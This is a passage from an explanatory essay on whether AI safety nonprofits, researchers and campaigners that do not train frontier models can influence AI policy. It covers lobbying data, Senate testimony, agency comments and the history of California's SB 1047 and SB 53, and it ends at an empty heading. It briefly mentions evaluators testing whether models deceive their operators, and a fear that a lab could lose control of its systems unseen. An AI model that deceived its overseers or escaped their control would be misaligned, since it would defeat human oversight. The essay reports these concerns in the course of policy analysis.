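# The policy influence of AI safety organizations that do not build frontier models

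## Which organizations are these, and what is the seat-at-the-table claim?

AI policy covers the laws, international agreements, technical standards and company commitments that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are called frontier developers, or "labs" for short. Many nonprofits, university teams and research institutes, here called outside groups, also work on AI safety or AI policy but don't train frontier models.

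People who worry about AI have long disagreed about how much groups that don't build frontier models can achieve. Some think governments listen to whoever builds the technology, so anyone who declines to build it gives up a seat at the table. The answer affects where safety-minded researchers should work, what donors should fund, and whether founding another frontier company can count as a safety measure.

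### The outside groups

Some of these organizations write and lobby for legislation. In California, an organization can formally sponsor a bill, which often means helping to draft it, while a legislator introduces the bill as its author. Encode, which began as a youth movement, and the Secure AI Project have both sponsored California bills on frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington. It is fairly easy to see whether a bill these groups wanted has passed, but much harder to tell whether they were the reason.

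Research institutes work more slowly, by publishing analysis and briefing officials. They include RAND, a large nonprofit that has advised the US government on defense since the 1940s, and GovAI, which grew out of a research group at Oxford. An idea from one of their papers may appear in a regulation years later with no record of its source.

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Apollo Research, in London, is best known for checking whether models deceive the people who run them. METR, in California, assesses risks from AI systems more broadly. Joe Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he is moving to METR because he wants to show that independent checks are possible. But the labs hold the models that matter most, so these groups depend on the cooperation of the companies they check, no matter who funds their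 work.

Campaigners try to win over the public and make politicians feel that the issue is urgent. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter whose signatories asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. ControlAI lobbies legislators for binding limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. PauseAI organizes street protests where volunteers demand an international halt.

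The category also includes academics, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, who advise governments on the strength of their scientific standing. Bengio's work shows that the category's border is fuzzy. His open letter to lab employees, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), describes LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he plans to raise billions more. LawZero counts as an outside group today because it doesn't build frontier models, but that may change if it raises the additional billions.

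### Where policy can be influenced

Agenda influence is the ability to get a problem or proposal considered at all, which has to happen before anyone can write a rule. In the fall of 2026, Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke, and Bengio found their speeches "very similar" to his own. At least one person who doesn't run a frontier lab can therefore get a hearing at the Council. But Bengio is one of the most famous computer scientists alive, so his access is weak evidence of what a nonprofit with a staff of ten can expect.

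The next stage is drafting and amendment, where both labs and outside groups seek text influence, which means changing what a law, code or standard says. By October 2026 a draft AI bill by Anthropic had leaked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the proposal it modified. He was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden (preempted). The leak is evidence that a developer wants to write the text, but it isn't evidence of whether any legislator would have used it.

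Blocking influence is the ability to stop or delay a measure. Governor Gavin Newsom, for example, vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 after the legislature had passed it. A bill's supporters must win at every stage, so opponents can stop it by winning at just one. This matters when comparing labs with outside groups, because an actor who mostly wants no rule can look powerful with less effort than one who wants a rule.

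Advocates can also influence how agreements are enforced, a stage that is often overlooked. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments from the company. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) examines those commitments clause by clause. One gives OpenAI's nonprofit the sole power to appoint the directors of its for-profit company, and a power to remove them. Another requires those directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The update lists what OpenAI should put in a forthcoming report so that the public and the attorneys general can check whether it is meeting the commitments. If the attorneys general take this advice, the advocates will have influenced how an already settled agreement is enforced.

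### The claim in its defenders' words

Labs seldom put the argument in terms of a seat at the table. That version comes up more in conversation. In online discussions among people who work on AI safety, some say they have made it themselves, while others cannot recall ever hearing it. The labs have published several related but distinct arguments.

The bluntest version of the claim comes from OpenAI, whose 2018 Charter says that to address the social impact of artificial general intelligence effectively, the company must be at the cutting edge of capabilities, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." This is close to the claim at full strength, though "insufficient" is milder than "powerless". OpenAI has since rewritten its principles with less emphasis on general intelligence, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since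 the 2018 version*.

People often cite Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) as the classic defense, and it turns out to be mostly about research. The company gave four reasons for doing safety work on frontier models:

- The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow.
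- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone must develop compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that to require using large models.

According to a footnote, access to somebody else's model is not enough, because work such as interpretability (reverse-engineering what happens inside a model) and retraining requires building the systems in-house. The fourth reason is the one mainly concerned with policy. If safety proved close to impossible, Anthropic saw its role as gathering the proof and sounding the alarm so that the world's institutions could act. This argument is about evidence and includes almost nothing about regulators listening more to a company because it develops models.

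By 2026 the political part had become explicit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It calls the company's strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also ties commercial success to greater impact on AI development, "including policy issues and industry norms." Askell and colleagues thus argue that a good model leads to revenue and revenue to influence, but they do not claim in this argument that people without revenue have no influence.

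### The claim in its critics' words

Oliver Habryka, who ran a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, gave the best-known hostile paraphrase of the claim when he explained why he was closing the office. As he understood Anthropic's plan, its people thought that advancing capabilities would earn them "a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous," and that their greater care would then make the difference. He objected that the plan depends entirely on trust in the company's leaders, and that without such trust Anthropic is only "adding another player to an AI arms race," though he did not call the plan doomed.

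Other critics accept the logic of the claim but doubt that a frontier company will keep using its seat to argue for safety. A company that wants to stay at the frontier must keep raising enormous sums, and investors expect returns, so over time its policy staff may come to argue only for policies the company finds acceptable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, asks the more basic question of whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He was responding to Amodei's call for slower development, which came while Anthropic was, in Karpf's view, winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

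### Four things the claim asserts

Taken apart, the claim contains four separate assertions, and each could be true while the others fail.

The first assertion is that governments give frontier developers access that they deny to others. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst with considerable sympathy for Anthropic, writes in *Anthropic Against Itself* that the company's ability "to stay in the room" depends on continued performance at the frontier. Labs also have things to offer that a nonprofit does not. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic lists access to Claude for all three branches of the US government, formal agreements with Britain and Australia, and models that it submits to government testers before release. But a frontier model does not guarantee access. Leicht also notes that Anthropic kept its distance from the Trump administration and missed an invitation to a high-level White House event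 on AI. The assertion would be weaker if outside groups sat in the same hearings and drafting sessions as the labs, or if labs were excluded for reasons unrelated to their models. Access alone also does not show influence, so one has to ask what changed after the meetings.

Some people who otherwise reject the seat-at-the-table claim agree that frontier AI companies know things outsiders don't. Anthropic writes of having "a front-row seat" to a technology that is improving faster than most people realize. Benton, who left Anthropic, calls the frontier "invisible to everyone outside the companies" and fears that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Bengio urges lab employees to quit but grants that they have vastly more information than the public. The gap may widen as companies keep their strongest models for internal use.

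It is less clear whether an organization has to build a frontier model to get this knowledge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic permanently opened its safety practices to outside evaluators in September 2026. Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work had begun, and proposed that legislation include such embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's. For now, outside evaluators get this knowledge because a company allows it. If a law required that access, developers would lose much of their advantage. To test whether building a frontier model is necessary, one can look for rules that officials wrote well without the labs' private information, and for findings by outsiders that the labs had missed or kept quiet.

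The third assertion concerns credibility. When a company that would bear the cost of a rule says the rule is bearable, it gives legislators information that an advocacy group can't, because the group wouldn't bear that cost. Leicht describes Anthropic as providing "industry cover" for laws that opponents would otherwise dismiss as attempts to slow AI down. He writes that people privately reason that a policy can't be that toxic if Anthropic supports it. He argues similarly that a developer has some incentive not to raise false alarms about its own product, so people have more reason to believe its warnings.

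Yet the two uses of credibility interfere with each other, as Leicht explains. Once a company campaigns for a policy, skeptics discount the alarming findings it publishes, largely regardless of whether it is exaggerating. That gives the company a reason to publish more alarming ones, which the skeptics discount further.

The claim also assumes that the rule burdens the company, which needs checking in each case. When a working group appointed by Governor Newsom published draft recommendations on frontier AI, Anthropic replied that many of them already reflected practices it followed. A law that requires every company to adopt one company's existing practices adds little burden for that company and may burden its rivals heavily. Endorsing such a law may be sincere, but it is a weak signal because the company gives up little. Anthropic has backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois'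 SB 315 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so there are several cases to check. The claim fails where legislators already had the votes before the endorsement, or where they gave it no more weight than any other lobbyist's letter.

The last form of influence is setting norms by example, which Anthropic's chief executive calls a "race to the top." *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as a middle way between building recklessly and not building, in which a careful company shows that it can succeed commercially and so leads companies to compete on safety. In his later essay, Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, but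 the evidence offered for it is Amodei's own recollection, and he has the most reason to believe in it. He also concedes that the example has more influence when the company leads, and that leading speeds up the field.

OpenAI has made a similar claim about itself but drawn a different lesson. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it writes that its impact lies partly in "how we influence others," and points to vibrant competition as well as innovation on safety. Rivals copy speed at least as readily as caution. Evidence against the claim would include good practices that spread only once a law required them, or that began with an outside group before reaching the labs.

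### A strong version and a weak one

People draw two different conclusions from these four parts. The strong version is that people who decline to build frontier AI have little influence over how governments treat it. The weak version is that a safety-minded developer adds some influence that outside groups cannot, however effective those groups are. Someone can consistently reject the strong version and accept the weak one. A fair amount of the disagreement comes from people who defend the weak version when challenged but then act on the strong one.

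The strong version would be less plausible if outside groups had repeatedly put a problem on the agenda, changed a text or stopped a measure while the major developers wanted something else. One such case would not be enough, because the claim allows that groups that don't build frontier models keep a little influence. Cases in which a powerful lab wanted the same outcome would not count either. Bills that would have passed anyway are not evidence for either side. Leicht suspects that SB 53 was one of them, calling its success "somewhat politically overdetermined." If he is right, neither Anthropic nor the bill's sponsors can claim much credit for it.

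The weak version needs a different test, because victories by outside groups do not count against it. Evidence against it would be that laws are equally strong with or without a safety-minded developer's support, or that the developer's requests weakened the final text. It would also count against the weak version if someone else, such as an evaluator with legal access or a former employee, could provide what the developer does. The weak version may also be true only for a while. Leicht expects AI laws to pass increasingly through one side defeating the other and less through compromise, which would leave a company between the two camps with fewer people to persuade.

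Even strong evidence for the weak version of the claim would not settle whether to build frontier models. The arms race Habryka describes counts against building, and a company could gain real influence over policy while doing more harm by speeding up the technology than its influence undoes.

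## How is policy influence measured, and what do money and access show?

Testing either version of the claim means finding out who caused a policy, which nobody can observe directly. A legislature passes a given bill only once, so researchers can't rerun the session without the outside group, or without the developers, to see what each contributed. Political scientists have several ways around this problem, but none is very good on its own, and it's easy to pick the one that supports the side one already favors.

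### Four methods, tried on one invented bill

Suppose a small nonprofit persuades a state senator to introduce an AI safety bill with ten requirements that the nonprofit proposed. A large AI company asks the senator to cut five, and the senator agrees. A committee drops a sixth because of its cost, and the governor signs the remaining four into law. Did the nonprofit or the company have more influence?

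Researchers often start by counting money, lobbyists, meetings, and seats at hearings. Many of these numbers are public, so anyone can compare them. Suppose a company had thirty meetings with legislators and a nonprofit had six. The company would look five times as influential, even if one of the nonprofit's meetings led to a bill and most of the company's changed nothing. Counts also leave out whatever disclosure rules don't cover, such as a phone call between old friends or a policy paper that an aide read at the right moment.

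Another approach is to ask insiders who influenced a decision. Legislators, their staff and lobbyists may know that a single call changed a senator's mind, which no register would record. But each of them saw only part of the process, and most have a reason to slant their account. A nonprofit's director needs a victory to show donors, and a company's lobbyist has to justify a fee. Reputation can also bias their answers, since a staffer who has always heard that tech companies run the capitol will tend to name tech companies. In 2024, before any state had enacted a law on frontier AI, a congressional staffer told *TIME* that tech companies were by far the best at lobbying on AI, well ahead of the new safety groups. That is useful evidence of lobbying skill, but much weaker evidence of who would get their way on a particular bill.

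Preference attainment measures influence with a score instead of opinions. The researcher lists what each actor asked for and calculates the share of those requests that the final text satisfies. The nonprofit scores 40% because four of its ten demands survived, while the company scores 100% because it got all five of its cuts. But these scores don't reflect that there would be no bill without the nonprofit.

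How much influence each side appears to have had depends on the baseline. Compared with the bill as the senator introduced it, the nonprofit lost six requirements and the company removed five. Compared with the previous law, the nonprofit gained four requirements, and the company, if it wanted no law at all, now has to obey four rules it did not want. Both comparisons are accurate. A company that asks for amendments may have concluded that it can't stop the bill, in which case its requests show what it thought it could get rather than what it wanted.

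The score also depends on how people ask. If the nonprofit had asked for only the four requirements it ended up with, it would have scored 100% for an identical law. If the company had also asked for the other five requirements to be removed, without caring much about them, its score would have dropped to 60%, and one of its six successes would have been the committee's doing. A simple tally also gives a demand for outside audits the same weight as a demand for a web page. Public requests may also be insincere. Henshall (2024) reported in *TIME* magazine that many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but tended to push for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. Scoring those companies on their public letters would not have shown whether they got what they wanted.

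Now suppose an email shows that the senator's own lawyers had marked the same five requirements for deletion a week before the company wrote. The company still scores 100%, even though its letter changed nothing. Researchers find such emails through process tracing, the best of the four methods for showing cause. They reconstruct a decision step by step from drafts, letters, calendars and interviews, and check whether the supposed cause came before the effect, whether the people who made the change knew about the request, and whether somebody else had already asked for the same thing.

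It is also slow, and it depends on records that participants may not have wanted to keep. The findings depend heavily on where the researcher starts. An account of the invented bill that starts with its introduction will be mostly about the nonprofit, while one that starts with the amendments will be mostly about the company. Researchers also tend to trace bills that got far enough to leave records. If a company talks a senator out of a bill before anyone has drafted it, there are no amendments to compare and perhaps no document at all. Such blocking is hard to find with any method, and the bias probably hides more influence by large companies than by small nonprofits.

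Process tracing works better for California bills than for White House executive orders. California publishes each amended version of a bill, along with committee analyses that list supporters and opponents, so an outsider can at least establish the order of events. The White House publishes far less about how its staff draft an executive order. Part of the apparent difference between influence in Sacramento and influence in Washington may therefore come from differences in what is published.

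### What policy experts say about industry influence

There are few systematic studies of influence over US AI policy, and none of the three below compares frontier developers with outside groups across the whole process. In the one that relied on insiders, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation to serve private interests instead of the public's. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

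Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. Ten named academic capture, meaning industry influence over the research policymakers rely on. Nine named how companies manage the information officials receive. Seven named officials' deference to high-status people in the industry, and seven named media capture.

If the experts are right about agenda-setting, any argument that rests on amendments alone is weaker. An outside group could win most disputes over wording even if the companies had chosen which topics were discussed. Preference attainment would not capture this, because it scores only the demands that someone raised.

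But 15 out of 17 is the number of interviewees who mentioned agenda-setting, and it doesn't measure how much companies achieved that way. Wei and colleagues studied industry, so they have no matching figure for nonprofits or academics, and similar interviews about safety groups might well have put agenda-setting at the top too. The study gives good reason to believe that developers influence the agenda, but it can't show that they do so more than anyone else.

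### Who gets to testify

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined access more directly. The material was a series of six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach labeled each witness by affiliation and then coded the testimony for recurring ideas. Grouped together, the labels give this breakdown:

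| Affiliation | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry together with academia or ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia | 4 |
| Media companies and media trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry," but that depends on how one counts. The eight witnesses with only an industry label are well short of half. Adding those with mixed labels brings the count to 11, and adding former insiders brings it to 13. But these additions include some of the industry's better-known critics, so a witness's affiliation is a poor guide to what the witness wants. The mixed group includes Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, came to the hearings to criticize the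 company.

The seat-at-the-table claim applies to even fewer witnesses. Only two of the 21, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies that are clearly frontier developers. A third, Brad Smith, represented Microsoft, OpenAI's most important early backer. The other five industry witnesses came from IBM, the chipmaker Nvidia and three smaller firms that testified at a hearing on election deepfakes. Amodei was the only frontier developer at his hearing, where the other two witnesses were academics, Bengio and Stuart Russell.

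That is decent evidence that senators don't listen only to developers, but it doesn't show that they listen to ordinary nonprofits. Leach labels nobody as currently in civil society, although David Evan Harris, one of the academics, also advised a California initiative on technology and democracy. The outsiders the senators heard from were mostly professors or people who had once worked in the industry. A small policy institute without such people might reasonably conclude that it had no access.

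Leach's larger argument is that industry witnesses gave the senators their basic picture of AI: that it will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies build American values into it. The senators did talk this way, but it's harder to show where they got these ideas. Leach pairs William Dally of Nvidia, who told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker used it at the first hearing, before Dally had testified, so the pairing isn't evidence that he got it from industry, though industry might have spread the phrase some other way. And the largest estimate of AI's benefits that Leach quotes, a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who had signed the 2023 pause letter.

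The pause proposed in that letter came up in these hearings within a few months. The Senate subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said he didn't think it would happen. The outside group that organized the letter had a little agenda influence there but no text influence.

Testifying at a hearing isn't always a privilege, either. Issue One, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of money in politics, says in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that the White House stepped in so that the chief executives of Meta and Alphabet would not have to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. If that is right, a count of witnesses would miss their access to the White House, because they used it to avoid testifying.

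### Who brings evidence to federal agencies

Congress leaves many details to federal agencies, which generally must invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before finalizing it. Anyone can comment, so formal access is equal, but what people send varies a lot. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 AI-related dockets (public files on proposed rules or requests for information) at ten agencies. Excluding duplicates, unreadable files and comments under two pages reduced the sample from 13,698 comments to 2,664.

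They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked its accuracy against comments they had marked up by hand, and compared types of commenter while holding length constant. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations, those from civil society organizations 2.3 times, those from trade associations 1.7 times, and those from individuals 0.6 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at roughly eight times the rate of businesses.

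This is evidence against one popular account of capture, in which companies give regulators more technical material than anyone else can match, because the outsiders provided more, at least in writing. But the comparison weakens the seat-at-the-table claim less than it seems to, because a frontier developer's most valuable knowledge concerns its own unreleased models, and there is often no published source to cite for that. A company could write a comment with no references and still tell an agency something that no university knows. The business category also covers companies of every kind, few of which train frontier models.

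Some of industry's evidence also reaches agencies through trade associations, which often represent the same companies. These associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write from experience and leave the law to their associations. A reader who looks only at comments signed by companies will therefore underestimate what the industry submitted.

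A long list of references also doesn't make a commenter neutral. 38 commenters, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of them were civil society organizations and ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues still describe civil society groups in general as "honest brokers," a term for experts who widen the range of options in front of a decision maker. That description seems too strong, because their data don't record which options a comment supports, and an advocacy group can cite many papers in favor of one policy.

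Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this changed regulators' minds, partly because many of the dockets haven't led to a rule. They cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, especially ones from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to officials wanting a record that will hold up in court. If he is right, the number of times an agency cites an organization may mostly reflect the agency's legal caution rather than the organization's influence.

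The wider research on rulemaking that Tran and colleagues review is inconclusive. Susan Webb Yackee and her coauthors found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Researchers who used computers to compare large numbers of comments with the resulting rules found weak links at best between what commenters asked for and what they got. Daniel Carpenter warns against concluding that an industry captured its regulator just because a rule matches the industry's wishes. Officials sometimes agree with a company for their own reasons.

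### What the two sides spend on lobbying

Money is the easiest thing to count. US law requires organizations that spend more than a modest amount on lobbying the federal government to report that spending every quarter. The early 2026 figures below come from two Axios reports, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except for Anthropic's second-quarter figure, which comes from Issue One.

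| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

The specialist AI companies spend less on lobbying than the older tech giants, but they are catching up fast. Anthropic spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 analysis of filings by the Washington watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, up 23% on the previous quarter and 61% on a year earlier. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech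 lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

Sources add up these totals differently. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies and months total $4.4 million. Axios reports $3.57 million for Google that quarter, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet. One possible cause is double counting, because a company's own filing generally includes the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income. Subsidiaries can also file separately. It is safer to follow one series over time than to mix two.

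Far fewer figures are available for outside groups. The clearest comes from Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, which puts the spending behind Americans for Responsible Innovation's federal lobbying team at $2.81 million. That sum may cover more than one year, yet it is less than half of what Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that lobbied for safety legislation, wrote in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* that safety advocates had "nowhere near the financial capital" that major tech companies used to limit regulation.

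Lobbyist numbers are similarly lopsided. Issue One found that six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, 111 of them for Alphabet. But some of these lobbyists have several clients, and outside groups can hire from the same pool. In 2024, several lobbyists from one firm represented both OpenAI and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, among the group's lobbyists. Even a nonprofit with a few million dollars, which can't match Alphabet's roster, can hire someone senators already know.

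### Why the totals say little about influence

Most of the money in those filings has little to do with frontier AI safety. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, according to Axios, and OpenAI's disclosures covered copyright, cloud computing and cybersecurity. In *Generative Influence*, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists in 2025 lobbied on AI, and Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, notes that they worked overwhelmingly for corporate interests. But AI was often only one of their subjects, and the disclosure forms sort lobbying into broad areas such as taxes or defense, so nobody can say how much of Meta's $5.9 million went to fighting or shaping AI rules. Safety groups spend nearly all their money on AI, so the gap in spending on that subject is probably narrower than the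 totals suggest.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told *TIME* that the legal definition of lobbying covers only conversations with staffers about specific laws, so the filings likely understate what tech companies spend to influence legislators. Federal lobbying filings also exclude election spending, which falls under separate rules, and activity in the states, where some outside groups do much of their work. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other.

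Corporate money isn't all spent against safety rules, either. POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic's lobbying budget counts toward the industry total even though the company has endorsed several of the state laws that outside groups wanted. Companies outside AI also spend against the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members don't want developers training on their music for free, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, a sum that Bloomberg Government compares with Nvidia's.

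Even perfect spending figures would not show whether lobbying affects influence or influence affects lobbying. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in its first year and just over $5.1 million in total by early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The steepest rise came while the company was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Anthropic was probably spending more because it had less influence with the administration than it wanted. Conversely, a company that officials already agree with has little need to lobby them. A researcher who compared spending with favorable outcomes could therefore find almost any relationship, including a negative one.

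Access at the highest level raises a different difficulty for the seat-at-the-table claim. Issue One uses that phrase about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom the Trump administration appointed to a White House advisory council on AI. He joined Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen, who made their names in chips, business software and venture capital and did not need a frontier model to be appointed. At the time, Anthropic had one of the best frontier models and was at odds with the same administration. Wealth and industrial weight seem to explain these appointments better than frontier research does. This weakens the claim, but it offers little help to nonprofits, which lack both.

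Membership of a council shows that officials were willing to listen, as do the separate workshops that the EU held for model providers while experts drafted its code of practice. Whether listening changed their decisions has to be checked in the text of the policy. Issue One reports, for instance, that Meta worked behind the scenes to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy. Meta's lobbying budget shows that it could afford to try, but to find out whether it had any influence, a researcher would need the drafts from before and after, and somebody on the committee staff willing to explain the difference.

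## Who shaped California's frontier AI bills?

California's legislature passed two frontier AI bills in consecutive years, both by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a much narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. Nonprofits sponsored both bills, Anthropic negotiated over them, and much of the rest of the industry fought them. The bills allow an unusually direct comparison of what each side asked for with what it got, although the most important bargaining happened in private.

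### The bill the sponsors wanted

SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm; Encode Justice, now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action, an economic advocacy group. The public record doesn't show which wording came from Wiener's staff and which came from the sponsors. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, that sponsors in California can be in the room while legislators settle a bill's details. She said Encode was there for many of the negotiations on both bills.

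The original SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and others of similar ability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the March text. Before training one, a developer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could rule out certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that couldn't certify this had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, and it could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee these requirements. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

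Legislators then made the bill stricter in places. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed an exemption for models that developers had certified as safe and added a requirement for independent audits from 2028, according to its *SB 1047* (2024). By then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Wiener accepted the changes at the committee's hearing, according to a transcript on CalMatters.

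### What developers, investors and academics asked for in 2024

Much of the industry wanted no bill. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI instead and suggested that companies would leave California (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). According to ThePrint, Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make the state unfavorable to AI development. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener the bill would "hinder innovation and investment".

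Academics disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who used to work at Google, wrote that it would harm the AI ecosystem, especially smaller developers. Bengio called it "a positive and reasonable step," and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also supported it. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill.

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Brice reported that Anthropic objected, among other things, to letting the attorney general sue a developer for negligence even if no disaster had happened. The committee's August amendments largely met this objection. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, they let the attorney general seek an injunction, or sue if a company's AI caused a catastrophe.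 The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a looser standard, and made lying to the state a civil matter instead of a crime. They eliminated the Frontier Model Division but kept a smaller board to write audit standards.

It's hard to say how many of these changes Anthropic caused. Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*), so others had made at least some of the same requests. Anthropic (2024) described the new text in an August 21 letter to Newsom as halfway between its suggested version and the original, with many of its amendments adopted and many not. It now believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain of this", and it still worried about broad enforcement and extensive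 reporting duties.

Anthropic had substantial influence on the bill's text for one company, and more than OpenAI or Meta could show at that stage. But the changes that can be traced to Anthropic made the bill easier on developers. Those changes could have been defended if they had persuaded the governor to sign the bill, but he did not sign it.

### The veto

Newsom's veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), faulted SB 1047 for focusing only on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for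 a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

This explanation doesn't fit well with Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models and applies its strictest duties only to the richest developers. The trade associations that had opposed SB 1047 pointed out the problem in their letters on the new bill. Newsom may have minded the narrow scope less because the duties were lighter, or the scope may have mattered less to him than the opposition to SB 1047. That bill had 165 companies and organizations registered against it, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributed the veto to industry pressure. Nothing Newsom has published settles the question, but a campaign of that size probably had some effect.

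### How an academic report became the basis for SB 53

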